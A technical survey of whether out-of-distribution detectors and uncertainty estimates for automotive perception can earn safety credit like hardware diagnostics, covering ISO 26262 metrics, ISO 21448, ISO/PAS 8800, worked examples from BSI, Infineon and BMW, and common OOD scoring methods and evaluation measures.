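# Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation as safety mechanisms for automotive perception

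## How hardware diagnostics work and how perception fails

Automotive perception is the part of a driving system that uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out what is on the road and where. Deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from labelled examples, now do most of this work. Because these networks make mistakes, researchers have proposed runtime monitors, components that check the perception function while it is operating and can reject its output or trigger a fallback such as slowing down. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, for example, scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Other monitors estimate how uncertain the network's output is.

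Carmakers already use monitors to detect hardware faults. A lockstep processor does every calculation twice and compares the results. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that expose corrupted ones. In a safety analysis, engineers may subtract the faults that these devices catch from the faults that count against the design. Whether they can give a monitor on a neural network the same numerical credit depends on what justifies the credit for hardware and on how closely perception failures resemble hardware faults.

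### How a hardware diagnostic earns credit

The rules are in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Its vocabulary part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits the standard's scope to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, in which something departs from what its designers intended.

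Developers first rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause it, and how well people could still avert it. The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. An event gets ASIL D if it could kill someone in a common driving situation and the driver would have little chance of preventing the death.

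ISO 26262 treats random hardware failures differently from systematic ones. A random failure, such as a memory cell that sticks at zero, occurs unpredictably in one part of one car. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design or manufacture, and every car with that mistake fails in the same way under the same circumstances. ISO 26262 assigns failure rates only to random failures. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) explains that probabilistic methods cannot model systematic failures, such as those of deterministic software, and that the standard relies on a disciplined development process to prevent them.

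Engineers state the rate of random failures in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. *Safety Assessment and Design of Dependable Cybercars* (Munir, 2017) says they can take the figure from a recognised industry handbook, from tests and field returns, or from expert judgement. The resulting estimate is often rough. Engineers pair the rate with a fault model, which lists the ways the part can fail. *Functional Safety Analysis and Embedded Safety Mechanisms Implementation* (Gravagnone, 2025) gives the usual faults for a car's microcontroller. A memory cell can stick at one value, become unreachable, or flip when the processor writes to its neighbour. The processor can skip instructions, execute the wrong ones, keep the wrong time or produce wrong results.

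A safety mechanism is a technical function that detects faults or failures and controls them so that the vehicle reaches or keeps a safe state. In a lockstep processor, two identical cores on the same chip run the same program, often with a fixed delay between them so that a single disturbance does not affect both at the same step. A comparator checks their results, and a mismatch triggers an error signal or a reset. The simplest mechanism for memory is the parity bit, an extra bit per word that makes the number of ones even. It detects one flipped bit but not two, and it cannot identify which bit is wrong. Error-correcting codes add more bits and can also locate errors. On the microcontroller family in Gravagnone's case, the codes for flash memory detect up to three wrong bits and correct up to two.

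Diagnostic coverage is the share of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. ISO 26262 uses three levels, low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%), and lists common techniques with the level each can plausibly reach. Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* reproduces these ratings, with the parity bit rated low and error-correcting codes rated high. A watchdog, a timer with its own clock that checks for regular signals from the processor, rates low if it detects only late signals and medium if it also detects early ones.

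If a part has a failure rate λ of 100 FIT and any of its failures could violate a safety goal, undetected failures occur at a rate of λ × (1 − c), where c is the coverage. That rate is 1 FIT with 99% coverage, 10 FIT with 90% and 40 FIT with 60%. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* treats 9,500 hours as a typical working life for a car. Over that time, this part would fail about 950 times in a million cars, and a mechanism with 99% coverage would miss nine or ten of those failures.

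The single-point fault metric (SPFM) extends this arithmetic to the whole design. A single-point fault leads directly to the violation of a safety goal and has no safety mechanism against it. A residual fault is the portion that slips past an existing mechanism, the 1 FIT in the example. The metric sets the sum of both against the total failure rate of all safety-related hardware:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

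For the part above, on its own, the result is 1 − 1/100 = 99%. Gravagnone gives these targets:

| Integrity level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Remaining rate of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 FIT |

The last column is necessary because a percentage doesn't show how often the hardware fails. Munir matches low, medium and high coverage to ASIL B, C and D, but the match is approximate. The targets apply to the safety-related hardware as a whole, not to one mechanism, and the 97% target for ASIL C lies between medium and high coverage.

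The latent-fault metric deals with safety mechanisms that are themselves broken. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* works through an electric power steering system in which a driver chip, with an estimated failure rate of 28 FIT, switches the current to the motor. If the current is implausibly high, a software check opens a relay and cuts the power. With 90% coverage, the check leaves 2.8 FIT of residual faults. The other 25.2 FIT are harmless only as long as the relay works. A relay that has stuck closed causes no trouble by itself, and neither a test nor the driver notices it, until the chip fails too and the car steers on its own. Such an undetected fault, dangerous only in combination with another, is a latent fault. The example design therefore includes a second mechanism that tests the relay at every start. The metric is the share that remains after subtracting the latent faults:

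LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent / Σ(λ − λ_SPF − λ_RF)

Finally, a safety mechanism must detect a fault and react to it in less than the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to the hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. Otherwise, as Gravagnone remarks, there is no point in having the mechanism. Testing more often shortens detection time but uses more computing time. Designers may also require several detections in a row before an alarm to filter out disturbances, but this delays the alarm. Where an abrupt shutdown would itself be dangerous, as in steering, the system can enter an emergency operation with reduced performance before it reaches the safe state.

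### Perception failures without a broken part

Suppose a lockstep processor runs a pedestrian detector that misses a person in dark clothes at dusk. Both cores apply the same learned weights to the same image and get the same empty result, so the comparator registers no mismatch. The memory check also passes, because the weights are exactly those that training produced. A gap in what a network has learned is a systematic failure, and Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* states that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures because both copies would have the same faulty behaviour.

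An object detector usually outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. It can miss an object, so the car does not brake for it. It can also report an object that is not there, and the car may brake hard in front of following traffic. If it assigns the wrong class, such as labelling a cyclist as a parked motorcycle, the planning software will predict the wrong movement. If it gets the position wrong, the car may brake too late. Detecting these errors requires different monitors. A threshold on the confidence score can flag a doubtful box but not a missed object, which has no box to score.

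Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, consider faults in DNN-based perception fundamentally different from those in other automotive components, partly because training data is unlikely to cover everything a car will meet. These faults are also difficult to detect in practice. In older car electronics, a monitor can often compare an output with permitted values. The second level of the three-level monitoring concept that German manufacturers drew up for engine control does this, and the third level checks the microcontroller. Perception has no equivalent set of permitted values, because the network itself has to determine whether a pedestrian is standing ahead, and nobody supplies the correct answer during the drive.

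Safety engineers call the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit of specification or performance that can cause hazardous behaviour even though nothing is broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses these insufficiencies under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). An incomplete requirement is a specification insufficiency. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a front radar as an example of a performance insufficiency. Either kind becomes hazardous only in particular scenarios, and the circumstance that exposes it is called the triggering condition. Rain is a common triggering condition. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) includes a case in which rain degrades camera-based detection and the remedy is to activate another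 sensor.

A functional insufficiency is present from the first day in every car with the same software, and its effects appear as often as the triggering condition does. Unlike a chip, it has no failure rate of its own. Munir says of software in general that the probability of failure depends on how likely the triggering inputs are and does not grow with operating time. A rate measured in Arizona would therefore not hold in Norway, and one new design of high-visibility vest could cause the same error across a whole fleet.

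The distinction between faults and insufficiencies is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns a photodetector's loss of sensitivity to ISO 26262, and dirt on a radar cover or scattering by particles in the air to ISO 21448. But a cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both standards, and a sensor that has drifted out of alignment with age may fall under either, depending on the analysis.

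The arithmetic above applies to faults. ISO 21448 treats functional insufficiencies separately because they need different measures, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). The paper criticizes the effort needed to keep the two frameworks aligned. It also finds ISO 21448 vague on how to derive a verifiable performance for one component from an acceptable risk for the vehicle. Giving credit to a perception monitor would require that derivation.

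### Outside the design domain and outside the training data

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed a driving function for, such as motorways in daylight without snow. The training distribution is the statistical make-up of the data the network learned from. A car can be inside its ODD and still encounter inputs outside the training distribution, or the reverse.

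Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with traffic signs. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it from only a handful of training images. The network may also fail to recognise a sign because its developers chose the training settings for the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues count that case as OOD too, but it is more useful to call it a model error, because a detector that measures how much an input differs from the training data is unlikely to flag a sign that the data contained. Conversely, when somebody uses a motorway function on a country road, the car is outside its ODD, but the camera images may closely resemble the training data.

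An ODD is a written specification, and the car can check parts of it directly with a map, a clock or a rain sensor. The boundary of the training distribution, however, is only implicit in a large set of images, so an OOD detector has to estimate it.

Inputs can be OOD because conditions have changed or because a new kind of object has appeared. Changed conditions are a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. The standard example is a network trained on daytime images and used at night. The objects still belong to classes the network was trained on, and it may well classify them correctly, in which case an OOD alarm is false. A new kind of object is a semantic shift. A classifier without a class for horse-drawn carriages cannot label one correctly, and will either assign it a wrong class or treat it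 as background.

Hodge and colleagues list several causes of covariate shift, including more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, gaps in data collection, and the export of a car from the United States to Britain. They also list hardware faults, such as a camera that produces blurred images. An OOD alarm therefore does not show whether something is broken.

Uncertainty can come from noisy data (aleatoric uncertainty) or from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). With noisy data, more training does not help. A distant pedestrian may cover a dozen pixels, and training cannot restore detail that the camera did not record. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data contained too few similar examples, so adding more of them would help. A better sensor or a lower speed reduces the effect of noise, whereas a gap in knowledge calls for new data or a smaller operational design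 domain (ODD). A network's ordinary confidence score does not separate the two types, and Yatbaz and colleagues caution that such scores may not be realistic.

### What the credit for hardware rests on

Hardware diagnostics can receive credit because six conditions hold, at least approximately. A perception monitor needs a counterpart to each condition to receive comparable credit.

1. A listed set of faults. Chip designers can enumerate the places where a circuit may fail. In *New categories of Safe Faults in a processor-based Embedded System* (2020), the list for one small processor has 115,137 entries. The corresponding list for perception would contain every way in which a road scene can defeat the network. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) points to the root of the difficulty: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both presuppose exhaustive requirements, and it is hard to see how anyone could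 specify exhaustively what a pedestrian looks like.

2. Known rates. Coverage turns into remaining risk only after multiplication by a failure rate. If nobody knows how often the network errs within its ODD, a monitor that catches 99% of the errors still leaves an unknown number.

3. A measured detection share. For the same small processor, self-test programs detected 96,696 of the listed faults, about 84%, or 88% after the removal of faults that can do no harm. The average conceals a wide spread: 95% in the arithmetic unit, under 18% in the unit that handles exceptions. (This count gives every fault equal weight, while diagnostic coverage weights faults by their rate.) The counterpart for a perception monitor is the miss rate, the share of the events it should catch that it does not flag. A miss rate from a test set carries over to the road only as far as the test set resembles the road.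 It also has to come with the false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags. Two healthy lockstep cores agree, so their comparator seldom raises an alarm without cause. A threshold on a score trades misses against false alarms, and every false alarm reduces availability, the share of operation in which the function may be used. Hodge and colleagues accordingly recommend specifying both rates together.

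4. Sufficient independence. A watchdog has its own clock, and a fault escapes a lockstep comparator only if both cores fail in exactly the same way. Many perception monitors work on the same camera image as the network, or on the network's own internal signals. Hodge and colleagues call a detector that is part of the network a filter and one that surrounds it a wrapper. The filter is cheaper to run, but its performance is tightly coupled to that of the network. *Connected Dependability Cage* proposes a redundant perception path, possibly without AI, which comes closer to the hardware idea.

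5. Timely reaction. An alarm can trigger a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, or a handover to the driver. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres per second. A monitor that waits for five suspicious frames at ten frames per second has used up some 7 metres before any reaction begins, and a handover takes longer still. For a pedestrian who steps into the road close to the car, only an automatic reaction has a chance.

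6. A check of the checker. Gravagnone describes a lockstep comparator that tests itself continuously by injecting faults. Such checks are hard to get right even in hardware. In a case study of an error-correcting decoder in *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms*, coverage of multiple-point faults in the decoder's active part was 15.7% with one error flag as the diagnostic and 47.7% with two. A perception monitor could process a few stored images at every start, with known scores. That would show that the software still computes what it computed at the factory, but not that its alarm threshold suits the street outside.

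## What ISO/PAS 8800 and SOTIF say about runtime monitors

Carmakers who want credit for a perception monitor first need to know which standard governs it. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the parts of a car that use AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full international standard.) The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, describes how the three fit together. Developers follow adapted clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and an extended version of ISO 21448 for its insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers functions outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but does not depend on interpreting the road.

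Parts of the same system can fall under different standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on a network that estimates battery charge, places AI models and the AI system as a whole under ISO/PAS 8800. It keeps components without AI, such as a pre-processing step, under ISO 26262 even if they sit inside the AI system. On this reading, a fixed rule that rejects dark images comes under ISO 26262, while a trained OOD detector comes under ISO/PAS 8800. An ISO 26262 process can show that the software applies the brightness limit correctly, but ISO 21448 covers whether the limit catches the images on which the network fails, because that is a question of performance.

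The standards can also lead to different conclusions about whether an event needs a safety mechanism. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) analysed a hands-off driving function for motorways. In their scenario, perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, so the car offers the function and the driver accepts. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated the event as QM (quality management), which is below ASIL A, and defined no safe state, because the driver remains responsible. Their ISO 21448 analysis used the same severity and controllability ratings, which were high enough to require further assessment of the remaining risk. A monitor that prevents this event would therefore have no safety goal under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448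 gives a reason to build it.

### Monitors in ISO/PAS 8800

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 covers any AI that may have to meet safety requirements, including AI that performs the driving function and AI used "as a safety mechanism". A trained monitor is therefore within scope, and its developers need safety requirements, suitable data and test evidence for it, just as they do for the network it monitors.

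The full text of ISO/PAS 8800 costs 227 Swiss francs, but the table of contents is free and lists several clauses relevant to monitors. Clause 9.5.2 covers safety requirements for managing uncertainty, and 9.5.5 covers metrics, measurements and threshold design. Clause 10.5 gives examples of architectural and development measures, which Annex G also covers, and 14.6.2 covers technical safety measures during operation. A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 had more detailed headings for Annex G, including out-of-distribution data and its mitigation, environment monitoring, and architectural redundancy. The draft also listed confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification, but under training measures.

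ISO labels Annex G informative, so it contains no requirements. A developer can conform to ISO/PAS 8800 without installing an OOD detector. Annex C, also informative, is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. The draft of Annex C had headings for part 4 (system development) and part 6 (software) of ISO 26262, but none for part 5, which contains the rules for random hardware failures.

### An argument in place of a coverage target

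Neither the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 nor the published accounts by engineers who have worked with it mention a minimum detection rate for OOD detectors or a required accuracy for uncertainty estimates. According to the introduction, AI has too many uses in cars and is changing too quickly for ISO to set detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. Developers have to build an assurance argument for each project instead.

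*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that developers must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from AI errors. They may choose architectural measures, development measures or both, and must argue that the combination is effective. If the AI meets its safety requirements for only part of the input space, they must also tell the engineers of the surrounding system.

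In practice, this means developers must justify any credit they claim for an OOD detector, and must do so for a particular network, sensor and ODD. ISO 26262, by contrast, rates a parity bit as low coverage in any car.

Such an argument can still contain numbers. As a proof of concept, Abbaspour and colleagues derived numerical requirements for the module that decides whether the car is on a suitable motorway. At least five times a second, the module combines satellite positioning, camera and radar data into a confidence score. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which means alerting the driver and slowing down under control. During validation, engineers compare the observed risk with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the threshold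 to 0.85.

Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, a system makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the first requirement would allow 1,800 errors where the second allows one. The two are hard to reconcile unless they count different things.

The threshold of 0.80 has a clear meaning only if the score is calibrated, so that the car is inside its domain in about 80% of the cases with that score. The nine requirements in the final list do not include calibration or a separate limit on needless alarms, which would become more frequent with a threshold of 0.85. The risk target is also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that events occur no more than once per million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres without one.

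### The BSI stop-sign example

Hawkins wrote a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for BSI, the British national standards body, which published it in January 2025. In the example, a network finds and classifies traffic signs in camera frames. Its results and data from other channels go into a database of nearby objects, which the decision software acts on.

The requirements start with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs they expect on such a distance, which gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The car sees each sign in many frames, so they also consider how many detections the decision software needs and how far the car takes to stop on a bad road. Hawkins does not give the figures for these steps, but states the resulting requirements:

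- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds. At ten frames per second, that makes 58 frames, of which the network may miss about three. Three scattered misses do no harm. But a network also reaches 95% if it recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never recognises the twentieth because it is behind a branch. The car would then drive past one stop sign in twenty. The frame-by-frame target limits missed signs only if errors in successive frames are largely independent, but the same branch, fog or damage usually affects successive frames of a sign. The second requirement is also loose on its own. An error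 in 1% of frames amounts to one false stop sign every ten seconds, so the decision software has to wait for several detections before it brakes.

Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with mean average precision, a single score that developers can use in training. It combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. The network must score at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Because one score can hide a trade-off between misses and false detections, the developers must also justify the claim that 0.90 satisfies the original requirements.

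The training data came from about 52,000 images of German roads. The developers removed signs that do not exist in Britain and added synthetic images of heavy rain because they had too few real ones. In verification, the selected network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale.

Only the pre-processing software monitors the network's input at runtime. It might reject frames that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage such as dead pixels. A rejection could trigger a safe state in the surrounding system. Hawkins presents these measures only as possibilities, and sets no threshold, permitted miss rate or permitted false alarm rate for the filter. The example contains no OOD detector or uncertainty estimate. The filter can catch some covariate shifts, but it would pass a sharp, well-lit picture of an unfamiliar sign.

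If this simple filter rejects a dim frame that contains a stop sign, the developers have to decide whether the frame counts as a miss. The example does not specify this. If rejected frames do not count, a stricter filter improves the network's measured performance while the car spends more time without sign recognition.

The haze test also creates a need for monitoring that the example does not meet. Hawkins suggests that engineers might have to restrict the vehicle to driving below a certain level of fog. The car would then have to measure fog while driving, but fog is not among his examples of reasons to reject a frame. The work ends with verification of the network, before the operation phase, where this problem would have to be solved. As it stands, the network has to meet the 95% target with no benefit from the monitor counted towards it.

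### OOD detection in a motor controller

The chipmaker Infineon and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) tested OOD detectors as a measure during operation, though for a task much simpler than perception. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that replaces the position sensor of an electric motor by inferring the rotor's angle from currents and voltages. The team allowed an error of 3 degrees and disturbed the inputs with, for example, noise, a constant offset, a change in amplification or a delay.

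They compared four detectors. The first two measure how far an input lies from typical training data. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the input signals vary together, and the other uses a variant that needs less computation. The other two, kernel density estimation and a histogram method, estimate how common similar inputs were in the training data and flag the rare ones. Ideally, a detector would raise an alarm only once a disturbance made the network's error too large. The team therefore judged the detectors by whether they warned of model errors, which is a harder test than recognising unusual inputs.

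No detector passed for all disturbances. The distance measure that needs less computation did best when the amplification changed, the Mahalanobis distance when the signals arrived late, and the histogram method when there was a constant offset. Even these results fell short of what the team wanted. They may also overstate how well the detectors would work on the road, because the team tuned the alarm threshold separately for each kind of disturbance, and the kind a car will meet isn't known in advance.

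None of the detectors flagged brief dropouts or frozen values. Scholz and colleagues accept this because the network remained within its tolerance. But these faults affected only about 1% of the samples, and the test required only 95% of all predictions to be within 3 degrees. The network could therefore have passed with large errors in most of the affected samples.

Scholz and colleagues conclude that OOD detection alone may not be enough, and recommend monitoring at three levels. At the component level, OOD detectors, plausibility checks and confidence estimates monitor the network. At the system level, simpler logic compares the network's outputs with expected behaviour and can switch to a backup controller. At the vehicle level, software checks that the car is still within its operational design domain.

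The second level is fairly easy for a motor, since a rotor cannot jump by 90 degrees between two measurements. Perception has no such physical limits to check against, so the most obvious way to check its output is with another sensor.

### From vehicle-level risk to a target for a monitor

BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, relies on such second opinions. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the safety work behind the system and criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for starting too late in the process. Users of ISO/PAS 8800 are supposed to have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The paper finds ISO 21448 vague about this breakdown at Level 3.

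The paper shows one way to derive the missing figures, with illustrative numbers. The car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car has to brake. Suppose that this happens once in 50 hours of operation, that every failure to react causes a collision, and that one collision in ten causes an injury of a given severity. If the engineers allow 10⁻⁹ such injuries per hour from this scenario, the permitted probability p of a failure follows from

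0.02 × 0.1 × p = 10⁻⁹, so p = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The system may fail in at most one in two million encounters. To show this by testing the whole system, BMW would need about two million successful trials.

The proposed design therefore uses three channels, based on camera, lidar and radar, and brakes when at least two request braking. If the channels fail independently and each has the same failure probability q, the vote fails with probability of about 3q². Each channel can then be allowed to miss about one encounter in 2,400, a rate that a few thousand trials could support.

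The same budget gives a target for a perception monitor. A camera network that misses one such vehicle in 1,000 would, on its own, fail at 2,000 times the permitted rate. A monitor would have to catch 99.95% of the misses early enough for the car to stop, whereas 99% counts as high coverage for hardware under ISO 26262.

The calculation for the vote is weakest in its assumption that the channels fail independently. If the vehicle is hidden from both camera and lidar in one encounter in 100,000, that rate alone is twenty times the budget. The paper calls the channels mostly independent and examines their dependence in a separate part of the validation. A monitor that works on the same camera image as the network also can't be assumed to fail independently of it.

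In the production car, a main channel combines data from all the sensors and plans a comfortable path. Separate safety checks each use one sensor. If the car's current state violates two or more of these checks, the system switches to a safe fallback path. This is a runtime monitor, but it compares sensors with each other and is not an OOD detector. *Connected Dependability Cage*, a research design, combines both kinds of check, with one monitor that applies voting to the outputs of several perception systems and another that checks for objects the training data may not have included.

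ISO 26262 lets engineers develop redundant channels to a lower integrity level, but only if each channel can meet the safety requirement by itself. No perception channel detects every obstacle, so *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* concludes that each of BMW's redundant channels must keep the original level. The risk calculation still takes the redundancy into account.

### Revisions under way

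Several of these documents are about to change. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), is a technical specification for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, and it comes closest to providing the missing link between vehicle and component. It includes examples of quantitative risk acceptance criteria and an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Work on a new version started on 1 December 2025, seven months after publication, according to the project entry in *Road vehicles* from DIN, the German standards body.

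ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), deals with AI and functional safety in all industries. Its measures include detection mechanisms for switching, supervision functions that keep behaviour within safe limits, ensembles, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. BMW's paper gives an example of a conventional safety function in a lane-keeping system, where a limiter caps the steering force whatever the perception software outputs. Engineers can develop the limiter to ASIL D because it needs no complex perception. It cannot keep the car in its lane, but it keeps errors small enough for the driver to correct.

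TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will add requirements in part 1, for use with existing functional safety standards (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

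ISO changed the status of ISO/PAS 8800 to "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, but the document remains valid. ISO is also preparing a series called ISO 8800, and received the proposal for part 1, on vocabulary, in March 2026. Part 2 will set general requirements for every type of AI, and ISO plans further parts with more detail on specific methods such as machine learning.

Two technical reports listed by DIN are also in progress, both begun on 2 June 2026. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* will provide worked examples. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* could give developers common ways to measure a monitor, but as a technical report it would not require them to reach a particular detection rate.

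## Out-of-distribution detectors on driving images

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify a detection rate that an OOD detector must meet, so developers who want credit for a detector need convincing test results. Most published tests on driving images concern semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. The detector also gives each pixel a novelty score.

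### From an image to a novelty score

The simplest score uses only the network's ordinary output. For each pixel (or each object, if the network classifies whole objects), the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K into positive values that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these values is the maximum softmax probability, and the novelty score is 1 − max p_k. An image gets a high score when the network spreads its output over several classes.

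This score can fail badly on a strange input because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a deer that a network confidently classifies as a car. The table uses invented logits for a network with four classes to show how this can happen.

| Input | Car | Truck | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Highest softmax value | Energy |
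|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| Deer | 3 | −2 | −5 | −6 | 99.3% | −3.0 |

Every logit for the deer is 6 lower than for the car, so the differences are the same and softmax gives "car" 99.3% in both cases. The energy score in the last column also takes the size of the logits into account:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The sum is about 8,161 for the car and about 20 for the deer, and the logarithms are 9.0 and 3.0. A threshold of −6 would accept the car and flag the deer. But energy only helps if unfamiliar inputs produce small logits, because a deer with the same logits as a car would pass both checks.

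Other detectors compare the input with the training data more directly. They use a feature vector, a list of numbers from inside the network that describes a pixel or an object. For the Mahalanobis distance, developers calculate the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of the training vectors in each class c. The distance of a new vector x from the class is

d_c(x) = √((x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (x − μ_c)).

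The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies within the class and how the features vary together. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a deviation of 4 in the first feature alone gives a distance of 4, while the same deviation in the second alone gives 0.8. The method works best if each class forms a single compact cluster.

A nearest-neighbour detector does not need that assumption. Its score is the distance to the most similar training vector:

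d(x) = min_i ‖x − x_i‖

The drawback is that storing and searching the training vectors takes memory and time. PixOOD, one of the strongest recent detectors, reduces them to 1,000 typical examples per class. For each class, it combines the distance to the nearest example with the class's logit, and it flags a part of the image if the combination is unusual for every known class (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*).

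Developers can also train the network with auxiliary outliers, which are examples from outside the known classes. A typical training loss has two terms:

L = CE(familiar examples) + λ · KL(p(outliers) ‖ uniform)

CE, the cross-entropy, penalises wrong answers on familiar examples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output for an outlier is from giving every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight of this term. The outliers may be objects cut from a general photo collection or images generated by another network. Autoencoder detectors, such as the one in the SMIRK emergency brake, instead score an image by how badly a network reconstructs it.

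### Three measures of detection

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the share of unfamiliar pixels that the detector flags and its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar pixel scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false, because road obstacles cover so little of an image. Suppose obstacles cover 0.12% of a frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, which is about 2,500 pixels. A detector that flags 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 1% also flags about 21,000 harmless pixels, so about nine out of ten flagged pixels are false alarms.

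Average precision (AP) shows this problem. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unfamiliar, and AP averages it over all detection rates. Guessing gives an AP equal to the share of all pixels that are unfamiliar, here 0.12%. The third measure, FPR95, is the false alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar pixels.

Researchers calculate all three measures after the test, when they know the correct labels. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) points out that measures such as AP avoid choosing a threshold, which any practical use requires. FPR95 does use a threshold, but researchers set it from the test data, whereas a carmaker has to set one before the car meets the obstacle.

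### Tests on single objects and familiar classes

Nitsch and colleagues at Ibeo (a lidar company), ETH Zurich and Stanford tested a detector on image patches that each showed one object. They trained one classifier on cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians from the KITTI driving dataset, and another on ten classes from nuScenes. They took unfamiliar objects from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. During training, a second network generated artificial outliers near the boundaries between classes, so the team did not have to collect any. The detector compared each object's logits with the average logits for the predicted class, using either the Mahalanobis distance or the angle between the two vectors (cosine similarity).

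With ordinary training, softmax was correct on 52% of the KITTI and ImageNet patches. Training with generated outliers raised this to 85%, and adding cosine similarity raised it to 90%. On nuScenes, cosine similarity and softmax were about equal after outlier training, at 87%. In one example from Vienna, softmax still classified a horse-drawn carriage as a car, while cosine similarity flagged it.

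These percentages are for the best possible threshold in each test. The task is also easier than on the road, since most ImageNet photographs look little like a KITTI patch and the object is already cut out. Some of the photographs may show cars, which would count as unfamiliar.

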